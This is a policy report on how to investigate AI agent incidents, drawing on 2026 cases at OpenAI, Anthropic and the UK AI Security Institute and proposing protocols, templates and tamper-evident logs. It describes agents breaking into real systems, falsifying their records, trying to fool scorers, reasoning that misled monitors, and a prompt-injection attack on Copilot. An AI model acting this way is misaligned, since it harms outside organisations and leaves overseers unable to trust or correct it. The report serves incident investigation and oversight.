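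One criticism Kahn repeats is harsher than the evidence supports. He asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the activity logs. METR and Redwood Research estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, but they attribute part of the gap to automatic restarts that erased an agent's recent work. Some transcripts also seem to end early, for unknown reasons. OpenAI should have kept better records, but the gap does not show that it discarded any.

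The more serious objection concerns OpenAI's power over the investigation. Common Dreams reports that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued that the only people known to have examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and computing credits, edited the result, and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR.

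The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, written before the findings came out, notes that METR had been explicit that its review would be brief and would not look for root causes. In the published report, METR argues that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and says that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and shared more data when asked. It also argues that if outsiders embarrass the first company that invites them, other companies may not invite anyone. METR admits that it had this concern in mind during the investigation and that it affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

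That admission supports the critics' case, because an investigator who worries about the next invitation has a reason to be gentle, even without pressure from the company. But the published findings were not gentle. They showed that hundreds of agents had joined an attack, that almost none had considered alerting a human, and that some had falsified their records. OpenAI also provided the extra transcripts that revealed the falsification, though it could have stopped after the first visit. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and describes the outside access as a further voluntary step.

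The terms probably limited what the investigators could study more than they distorted the findings. OpenAI states in its technical report that the outside assessment informed its own analysis and that other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public has no comparable independent report on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it responded properly.

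Negotiating an agreement in advance would help with the incentive problem, because the invitation would be automatic and an investigator would have less reason to fear losing the next one. It would not satisfy Arnold and Llerena, though, because a company could still refuse to sign or later withdraw.

The investigators spent six days on site, but their report did not appear until 26 August, 28 days after the agreement. Publication took most of the remaining time. The investigators submitted an expanded draft on 7 August and received OpenAI's comments and redactions on 12 August. They sent the last full draft on 19 August, and it went through two more rounds of redaction before it was published on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Some of this delay was useful because the August drafts prompted OpenAI to collect more data, but a deadline for each round of comments would still have helped.

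### Anthropic: three incidents, then four

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude, the company's AI model, had broken into real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. When Anthropic published an account on 30 July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

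Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which staff thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search, partly so that it could disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and the company discovered this only in August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic explained in a later, longer assessment that the missed set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

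After that, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This was a much stronger check, although Claude was again reviewing Claude's behaviour. Like OpenAI's third set of transcripts, it began with a simple, broad rule rather than a guess about where the problems would be. An outsider's data request exposed the gap, because someone at Anthropic had to list everything METR might need, and that list was longer than the one the company had used for itself. A standing inventory of which evaluations can reach the internet might have revealed the gap in July. But it would have had to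 record the actual connections, because everyone involved believed these exercises were offline.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. The main evidence was that Claude kept writing in its chain of thought that the internet was simulated.

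Anthropic later decided that this reasoning was biased. In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic also reran the model with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and it usually continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Studies of the model's internal activity weakly supported the same conclusion.

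Anthropic now says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude *said* it believed, and that it had been trying to publish quickly.

The July account already contained some of the contrary evidence. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had recognised early in the run that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and had then talked itself out of the idea. In the same account, Anthropic took some encouragement from an internal research model that had stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic later reran that model, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

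The basic facts about the three incidents held up much better than the explanation. Anthropic could have published the targets, dates and damage on 30 July and written "not yet known" under causes. A reporting template with separate fields for facts and explanations would make that standard practice. It would probably also reduce the temptation to offer a reassuring explanation while journalists wait for one.

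Misleading reasoning also affects automated checks. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read chains of thought after a run, would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. The same sort of error affected Anthropic's staff, its monitors and the AI analysts at OpenAI. At least one analyst should examine the agent's actions without reading its account of them.

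### The UK AI Security Institute: a fast stop and an open question

AISI had the quickest response of the three. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a test of hacking ability. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs.

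In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic agents, these agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately given it to them.

Because there were only 122 runs, staff could combine automated scanning with expert reading of the full set. One of the 10 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, about one in five. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.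 An analysis plan would need a rule for counting linked runs like these before anybody quotes a percentage.

AISI published its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The report was more careful about motives than Anthropic had been five days earlier. AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far had produced mixed results. A week after discovering the incident, AISI was still working out the scope of an independent review that it intended METR to carry out. An outside review was important because AISI had designed and misconfigured the test it was investigating. AISI also depended on Anthropic and OpenAI, which had made the models.

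The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran, so its general security monitoring caught the actions only afterwards. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said poor monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, defended the experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

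### Which delays could a plan have prevented?

A dormant protocol could have helped with the negotiations, data requests and hasty explanations that came after someone noticed the agents' behaviour, but it could not have shortened the days or months before that.

| Delay or gap | What happened | Could a prior plan have prevented it? (This report's judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | At least a week at OpenAI, three days at AISI, and more than six months for the oldest Anthropic incident | No. This needs monitoring during the run. |
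| Time to agree terms at OpenAI | 16 days after the attack ended, eight of them after OpenAI's public admission | Mostly, for the time after OpenAI knew. Signed terms would leave only the details of the case. |
| Narrow questions and dates | No study of training, wider patterns, safeguards or later breaches | Partly. A company might have accepted broader terms beforehand, but it could also have refused. |
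| Incomplete transcripts | About 30% of relevant activity until the third visit | Yes, largely. A simple selection rule could have been ready. |
| No times for individual actions | Investigators had to estimate them | Yes, if the plan had led OpenAI to change its logging before the incident. |
| Main model unavailable | Nobody outside could rerun it | Partly. A plan could provide for supervised access, but security might still come first. |
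| Falsified entries | About 7% of transcripts | No, but separate records beyond the agents' reach would have made them easier to detect. |
| Unreliable AI analysts | Errors, sympathetic readings, and much unread output | Partly. Investigators could have tested several models in advance and budgeted more time. |
| Slow publication at OpenAI | 28 days from agreement to report, with six on site | Partly. Deadlines for comments would help, but the extra data was worth waiting for. |
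| Missed transcripts at Anthropic | A fourth incident stayed hidden until August | Probably. A broad search rule would have been safer than a list of tests thought to have internet access. |
| Withdrawn explanation at Anthropic | The company mistook the models' stated beliefs for their actual ones | Yes. A reporting template could have kept causes blank until staff had tested them. |
| Unsettled outside review at AISI | No agreed scope a week after discovery | Yes. AISI knew that it ran risky tests and could have chosen a reviewer and terms beforehand. |

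## Are AI incidents predictable enough for templates?

A template for investigating AI incidents depends mainly on predicting which questions investigators will ask, and less on predicting what types of incident will happen or how often. ISARIC's planners did not know which disease was coming, but they knew doctors would want to know who was falling ill and who was dying. So far, the questions about AI incidents look fairly predictable, the types partly predictable, and the frequency hardly predictable at all.

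### How often incidents happen

Developers who run many agents on hard tasks should expect incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It began as material for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The list is far from complete, because METR's staff judged more than 100 solutions in their own tests to be cheating and included only the ones they found most interesting.

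It is much harder to predict how often a serious incident will happen. In Anthropic's first search, six of about 141,000 runs had attacked outsiders, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, it was 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The models and tasks were different, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so another developer could not use either figure to predict how many incidents to expect next year. A dormant protocol can be written without knowing when an incident will happen, so the frequency mostly matters for deciding how many investigators to keep available.

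### Which types recur

METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Examples of overreach in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of a closed test environment, getting around safeguards and using a security flaw to reach the internet. Its examples of deception include lying to users and discouraging them from checking a false statement. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both. METR found that agents routinely did such things on hard tasks, to finish or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

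Anyone who had read this in May would have recognised much of what happened in the summer. The incidents also shared several conditions. They all took place in tests of hacking ability, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents could reach the internet, by design at AISI and by mistake elsewhere, and many of the tasks were impossible or faulty.

The faulty tasks seem to have mattered a lot. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the real internet. In another, the model accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried seven more times. Anthropic later reran the model from the first incident from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, this time with a permitted way to abandon the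 task. It gave up within four turns in every rerun. But AISI found that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Meta seems to have had a similar case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, lists an August 2026 case in which one of the company's models reportedly exploited a security flaw in a real outside service during a cyber evaluation.

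This pattern could partly reflect where people looked. Anthropic's wider search covered much more than hacking tests and found no other incidents of similar severity, which suggests that hacking tests were the main source. However, the first filter looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that falsified a safety result without going online. Anthropic also built simulated programming tasks that were unrelated to hacking and could not be finished without crossing a boundary. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs. A template that covers only hacking tests would therefore be too narrow.

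The shared conditions will also become less useful for prediction because the organisations are removing them. AISI's cyber tests used to include open internet access as standard but no longer do, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic now tests new models on a faulty hacking task with no permitted solution. If these changes work, the next serious incident is more likely to arise under different conditions.

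### What surprised people

AISI wrote that its agents' behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. Anthropic said that it did not anticipate its incidents in pre-release testing either. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that the setting was real with signs that it was simulated.

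But Anthropic does not consider this a new kind of misbehaviour. It had already seen models reason their way to convenient conclusions and take reckless steps to finish a task. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. The severity did surprise Anthropic, but severity affects staffing and the activation trigger much more than the list of questions.

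The cooperation among agents at OpenAI is stronger evidence against predictability. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. METR and Redwood Research describe agents that risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Agents also set up personal mailboxes and rules for vetoing a plan. On the last day the investigation covered, some began signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Neither of METR's scales measures cooperation, and each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone. An investigator with a template based on Anthropic's incidents might have read each transcript as a separate incident and missed that hundreds belonged to one project.

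### The chance of a type nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next incident will be of a type not seen before. It equals f1/n, where f1 is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the total number of incidents.

This is because an incident picked at random from the list would have looked new, had it happened last, only if no other incident on the list had the same type. That is true of f1 of the n incidents. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f1/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types, which is exactly the chance that an incident will be of a type missing from n − 1 earlier ones.

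Suppose someone sorted METR's 44 incidents into types and found six types with a single case each. The six is invented, since METR has not published such a count. The estimated chance that the next incident is of an unseen type would be 6/44, or about 14%. The chance of at least one unseen type in the next ten incidents would be 1 − (38/44)¹⁰, or about 77%. So even if the chance per incident is fairly low, a template will probably have to be used on a new type of incident before long.

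The real figure could be very different. The estimate depends on how finely people sort the incidents. It is zero if they use two broad types with many cases in each, and 100% if they treat every incident as unique. Databases can also hide repeats. The AI Incident Database groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first reported case, so counting only the main entries would make unusual types look more common than they are.

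Selective reporting can push the estimate either way. METR took 18 of its 44 incidents from its own tests and left out at least 82 other cheating solutions. If all 82 belonged to types that already had an entry, and none matched the six types seen only once, the estimate would fall to 6/126, or about 5%. But the estimate could also be too low, because companies may not have detected or reported their strangest cases. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents. Anthropic's published model reports supplied 21 of the 44 incidents, and companies privately shared only two. The companies in METR's spring exercise could also redact or anonymise their information, or withdraw without an announcement.

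The formula also assumes that incidents are independent and that the mix of types stays the same, but AI models change every few months. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. New models can also behave in new ways. None of the agents in METR's catalogue had taken effective steps to erase evidence from their transcripts. By July, agents at OpenAI were falsifying entries in theirs, although only in small tests. The Good-Turing estimate is a good reason to leave room in a template for unexpected incidents, but it isn't yet reliable enough to use as a forecast.

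### Which questions investigators ask

METR and Redwood Research state in their incident report that six of the seven questions at OpenAI closely matched METR's earlier list. The match shows that METR was consistent, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have written the questions before the incident, because METR was a party to the agreement and published the list only a day before it, presumably with this incident in mind.

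The questions Anthropic and AISI chose to ask are a better test. The agreement at OpenAI had left out three topics from METR's list, and Anthropic later studied versions of all three. It searched for similar cases, put its models through simulated versions of the incidents, and examined its training records.

AISI first investigated its incident as a security failure, then added a study of how the model's failure to respect its limits had contributed (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and asked the model about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic and AISI both had dealings with METR, so these choices are not fully independent.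 Still, three organisations with different incidents and different interests asked many of the same questions.

### A back-test on the summer of 2026

A back-test would measure this more strictly. An investigator would write a template from the first incident and apply it unchanged to the second. She would count the questions and data fields that the second investigation needed but the template lacked, add them to the template, and repeat the process with the third incident.

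The table below does this roughly for the summer's cases. The starting template has the seven questions from OpenAI and the main data the investigators there used: instructions, transcripts, messages between agents, and approximate times.

| Investigation | Template | Missing questions (this report's own count) | Missing data fields (this report's own count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From OpenAI | Seven: Did the model know its target was real? Did it think it had permission? What would it have done in other circumstances? Do other models do the same? Are there similar cases in the records? Would monitors have caught it? Did training cause it? | Four: what the test machines could actually reach; a working copy of the model; training records; monitors to try on the transcripts |
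| AISI | The same, with Anthropic's additions | Two: What did the targeted people see and do? Why had the testers considered open internet access acceptable? | Two: accounts and posts on outside websites; network security alerts |

Seven gaps are a lot for a template with seven questions. But the parties at OpenAI had known about some of the missing topics and deliberately excluded them. If the template had contained METR's full list, it would have had four gaps.

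The fall from seven to two is encouraging but easy to overrate. Anyone counting now knows how all the cases turned out and may be too quick to treat a question as already covered. AISI's worst case was also bound to look familiar, because it involved Mythos 5, as Anthropic's did. A proper back-test would have two people count separately under a rule written in advance, and would include a very different incident, such as a falsified safety test.

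### How a template could mislead investigators

Investigators who start with a list may look mainly for what is on it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. When the first scan for deception at OpenAI missed the falsified records, investigators with a strict template might have marked concealment as checked and moved on. The definitions in a template can have the same effect. By a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents in the OpenAI transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Some earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that also counted other attempts to fool the scorer. A template with only one definition would have hidden how much the estimate depended on the definition.

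But investigators can also anchor without a template. Anthropic had no agreed plan in July and still settled too quickly on the explanation that it later withdrew. One remedy is for an analyst to read a random sample of transcripts and write down what seems important before seeing the template. The plan could also reserve some of the time and computing budget for questions it doesn't list.

Templates also become outdated. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities improved. A list of warning signs to search for might be useful for only a few months, though investigators will probably still be asking what the agent did, and in what order, ten years from now.

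A yearly review would therefore be too slow, and it would be better to review the template whenever a developer begins testing a new generation of models. METR's catalogue includes incidents involving Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and by September Anthropic was already studying Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A developer could run each new model through a simulation of the last serious incident and check whether the template still covers the model's behaviour.

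A more unusual problem is that the agents, unlike a virus studied under ISARIC's protocol, may read the plan. What the agents at OpenAI had read about their scoring affected their behaviour more than the actual scoring did. They had read the paper that describes the ExploitGym benchmark, and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not included that check. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers and could have got full marks by submitting them, but they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that did not exist, including by altering their own records. They did not seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too.

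Models may also change their answers depending on who they think will read them. Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5's transcript at various points and asked about real-world harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic said the answer was a private note that operators would not read. A model that had seen an investigator's interview questions might also adapt to them.

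Investigators can limit what an agent learns from a published plan by including only the general questions and withholding the details. An agent could gain much more from the exact search terms, thresholds and test wordings than from knowing that someone will ask what it did. Investigators could leave a dated, sealed copy of the details with an outside body, so that they can later prove they didn't change the plan to suit the results. Other researchers can't criticise a method they haven't seen, so the sealed part should be small, and investigators should publish it after use and write a new one.

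### A generic core with optional modules

Most of these problems are worse for a fixed plan, in which investigators follow the same steps every time. A fixed plan is quick to start and makes incidents easy to compare, but it can fail when the event differs from the one it was written for, as the influenza planners found when COVID-19 arrived.

The alternative is a generic core with optional modules, like REMAP-CAP's shared core and separate domains. The core would cover questions that apply to almost any incident: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, what reasoning they gave, what harm they caused, and how the test contributed. Investigators would add modules for features that only some incidents have. The table shows four possible modules and whether the summer's incidents would have needed them.

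| Module | When investigators add it | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Separate runs share messages, accounts or files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beliefs about the target | An agent attacks an outsider but treats it as part of the exercise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered records | An agent changes a record of its own actions | Yes | No | Yes: it edited public posts to look harmless |
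| Contact with people | An agent tries to influence someone outside the test | Slightly: some asked for access to private datasets | No | Yes |

Someone writing a fixed plan from Anthropic's incidents would have had no reason to include cooperation, but AISI needed it. The module on beliefs also has to be flexible. Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated, while Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. Asking only whether the model knew its target was real would have revealed little about why Opus 4.7 went ahead.

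The weak point of this design is that someone has to choose the modules. If the plan leaves too much open, investigators end up making most of the decisions after the event, which was one of RAPIDD's problems. A developer might also want to leave out a module that could embarrass it. The safest default is therefore to include every module and require anyone who removes one to publish the reason. Running an irrelevant module wastes some time and computing power, but if investigators leave out one they need, the evidence may be gone before they notice.

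The protocol should also have one blank module for a type of incident that nobody has seen before. The people drafting the protocol can't write the questions for it in advance, but they can name the person in charge, set aside a budget, and give that person, say, two days to write the first questions.

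## What records must exist before an incident?

Investigators can write new questions after an incident, but they can't recover an action that nobody recorded. Record-keeping is therefore the only part of a dormant protocol that must be running before anyone activates it. In August 2026, Anthropic was able to find an incident from January only because it still had the transcripts. Rerunning the agent can't replace these records, because language models choose their words partly at random and the agent may act differently the second time.

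The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a similar reason for keeping records in advance. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It warns that information about a serious incident is often scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns what happened.

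Some evidence exists only while the agent is running. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a hacked agent should contain. It points out that an attacker's text may be in the agent's context (everything the model can read at that moment) only briefly and be gone after the incident.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues took their approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's mistake back to the working conditions and the organisation behind it. In their framework for AI agents, the mistake is a cognitive error, and system and contextual factors help explain why the agent made it.

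*System factors* stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data, human feedback, the training method, the scaffolding and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. To test an explanation like that, an investigator needs a dated log of every change to the training and the surrounding software.

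*Contextual factors* are specific to the task. The instructions may be vague or contradictory, a tool may fail or give the agent too much power, or a web page may contain false or malicious text. The investigator needs records of the user's request, everything the agent read, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

*Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent handled its information. Ezell and colleagues distinguish four, and each would explain the invented Friday-night break-in differently:

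- Observation: the agent overlooked the company's name on the login page.
- Understanding: it read the name but took the company for part of the exercise.
- Decision-making: it knew that the server was real and put finishing the task first.
- Action execution: it meant to connect to the practice server and typed the wrong address.

These labels describe visible behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues don't assume that a model has a humanlike mind.

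The only activity logs they link to all three kinds of cause are the agent's reasoning, its actions and accompanying data such as times and run identifiers. A developer who can't save everything should probably start with those. They link user prompts only to contextual factors. That seems too narrow, because investigators need to read a request to tell whether the agent misunderstood it.

Public incident databases contain very few of these records. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor find their cases mainly in news articles, and journalists rarely have an agent's logs. The databases are useful for counting incidents by industry or type of harm, but much less useful for explaining why one happened. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A coarse classification could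 label both as collisions with the same technical cause. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) also finds that some databases lack the detailed fields needed for a thorough analysis.

Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, but the public advisories describe the attack without including the prompts or the model's reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Copilot treated the hidden commands as its user's or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two failures probably need different repairs, and outsiders can't check whether Microsoft made the right one.

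### A minimum record

Pustozerova and colleagues add three things to Ezell and colleagues' list: what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated each task to whom, and how agents communicate with one another. Their paper is about attacks on agents, but they suggest the same description of an agent could be used for incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The minimum record below combines the two lists and adds what investigators lacked in the summer of 2026.

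| Field | What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version, the degree of randomness, and any random seed | Which system acted, and can anyone run it again? |
| Full prompt | The system prompt, the task, and any memory or documents in the context | What did people tell the agent, and what else could it have known? |
| Reasoning | The complete chain of thought | What reasons did the agent give? |
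| Actions and times | Every command or tool call, with its time and the account used | What did the agent do, in what order, and with whose permissions? |
| Tool results | The exact output, including error messages | What had the agent seen when it made each decision? |
| File-system snapshots | The machine's files at the start, and changes after each action | What did the agent alter, and does that match the recorded actions? |
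| Network traffic | Addresses, times, amounts of data and, where possible, contents | Which outside systems did the agent reach, and what left the network? |
| Links between agents | Messages, shared files and accounts, and which agent started which | Is this one incident or many, and where did it begin? |
| Safeguards in force | Filters, monitors and permissions, with their versions and any alerts | What should have stopped the agent, and was it switched on? |
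| Human interventions | Approvals, edits and pauses, with what the person saw | Who could have stopped the agent, and did they know enough to do so? |

Clocks on different machines disagree, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. If one clock runs three seconds behind another, a reply that an agent sends after one second can appear to come before the message it answers. The log should therefore record a sequence number and the messages the agent had already read, as well as the time of each action.

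A recorded action may also be impossible to interpret without its context. If an agent using a web browser clicks on a point 412 pixels across and 630 down, an investigator needs a saved copy of the page to interpret the click. The page might show that the agent pressed "Approve payment". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap between low-level events and what they mean.

The record should contain both the planned permissions and supervision and what happened during the run. An agent may have access to 20 tools but use only two, and it may receive less supervision than its designers intended. A person who approves 200 commands in ten minutes spends an average of three seconds on each, so logging the run as "supervised" would be misleading. The record should also show both the intended safeguards and whether they were in place, such as the supposed lack of internet access in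 Anthropic's tests. The software should test the connection at the start of each run and save the result.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest saving a version number for memory and outside data where the source has one, and a full copy where it doesn't or where the agent can write to the memory. They also say it is unclear how much activity before and after an incident an investigator needs, which is a good reason to record whole runs and decide later what to delete.

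### What replaying an incident requires

Investigators can read a complete record to learn what happened. They can test why it happened by resampling, which means restoring the agent's machine to its state at a chosen moment, giving the model the transcript up to that point, and letting it continue.

To resample only the agent's next action, investigators can manage with the transcript and the model. To continue past that action, they also need a *saved environment* that can respond to it, including the files, installed software, scaffolding and network settings. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have either complete transcripts or environments, but resampling over many steps would normally require both. Resampling doesn't require the model to repeat its output word for word, which it may not do even with these records and the same random seed, because small differences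 in how the hardware carries out calculations can change the output.

Investigators also need *preserved weights*, the numbers set in training that make up the model, and a way to run the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI still had its main model but let nobody run it. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection. A developer could prepare an isolated set of machines for this beforehand. A testing organisation such as AISI has less control, because the weights belong to the companies whose models it tests. It would need each company to promise to keep every tested version for as long as the transcripts are kept.

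Finally, investigators need a *substitute for live outside services*. They can't let the agent attack the same company again, and the company will have changed its systems anyway. They can play back the recorded responses to requests the agent made in the original run, but they also need a simulated server to answer any new requests.

The simulation is likely to be the weakest part of a replay. A server with three files and no other users may look fake, and the agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. Investigators can check for this by first rerunning the incident unchanged. If the agent broke in originally but doesn't in any of 100 reruns, either the original was a rare event or the simulation differs in some way that matters. Investigators should find out which before testing anything else.

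METR also describes a more ambitious experiment: removing part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The developer must have kept the training data and be willing to pay for more training. A minimum record need not support this experiment, because it is too expensive, but a developer should at least keep a list of the data it used.

### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit its own log can mislead everyone who reads it later, so a separate machine should collect the records. That machine should accept new entries but no changes to old ones, and the agent should have no account on it and no way to get one.

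A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

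hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is log entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. A log with three entries has three fingerprints: h₁ = H(h₀ || r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ || r₂) and h₃ = H(h₂ || r₃). The fingerprints in this example are invented and have only four characters, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

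| Log entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes entry 2 to "Agent closes the page" |
|---|---|---|
| r₁: 21:04:10. Agent opens the login page | h₁ = 4f1a | 4f1a |
| r₂: 21:04:52. Agent logs in to the company's server | h₂ = b73c | 09de |
| r₃: 21:06:31. Agent copies 12 files | h₃ = e258 | 71a6 |

The third entry's fingerprint has changed, although the entry hasn't, because the fingerprint also depends on the second entry. An investigator who kept the original fingerprint, e258, can recalculate the chain, get 71a6 instead and conclude that someone altered the log.

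This works only if people who can edit the log can't also change the original fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain will still look intact. The developer should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation, which learns nothing about the log's contents from it. If the developer does this every minute, at most the last minute of entries can be changed without detection. The chain can't restore an altered entry, so investigators still need the protected copy.

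Hashing shows whether an entry has changed since the system added it, but not whether the entry was true when written. The falsified entries in the OpenAI transcripts would have passed a hash check because they were false from the start. Hashing also can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

Investigators need a second record from a separate system to catch such cases. Suppose the transcript shows the agent reading a manual at 21:06, but equipment outside its machine recorded 40 megabytes arriving from the company's server in that minute. At least one of the records must be wrong or incomplete. This comparison helps only if the agent can't tamper with both. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that doesn't show up in it, and they consider the completeness of reports an unsolved problem.

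### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Text is cheap to store. If the 1,300 or so transcripts from OpenAI averaged five million tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would take up 26 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which a large developer could also store cheaply. The main expenses of keeping an old model are protecting it from theft and keeping suitable computers free to run it.

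Snapshots can be much larger. Suppose each agent's machine holds 10 gigabytes and each agent takes 1,000 actions. Saving a full copy after every action would take 10 terabytes per run, or 13,000 terabytes for 1,300 runs. Saving one full copy per run and then only the changes, at 10 megabytes per action, would take 26 terabytes for all the runs. So a developer can probably store snapshots if it plans for them, but might struggle to add them in a hurry.

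Privacy is a more serious problem when agents work for customers, because the agents' logs can contain medical questions, passwords and private correspondence. Ezell and colleagues found in May 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the company normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose a limited default period, with longer retention when an investigation needs it or when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases.

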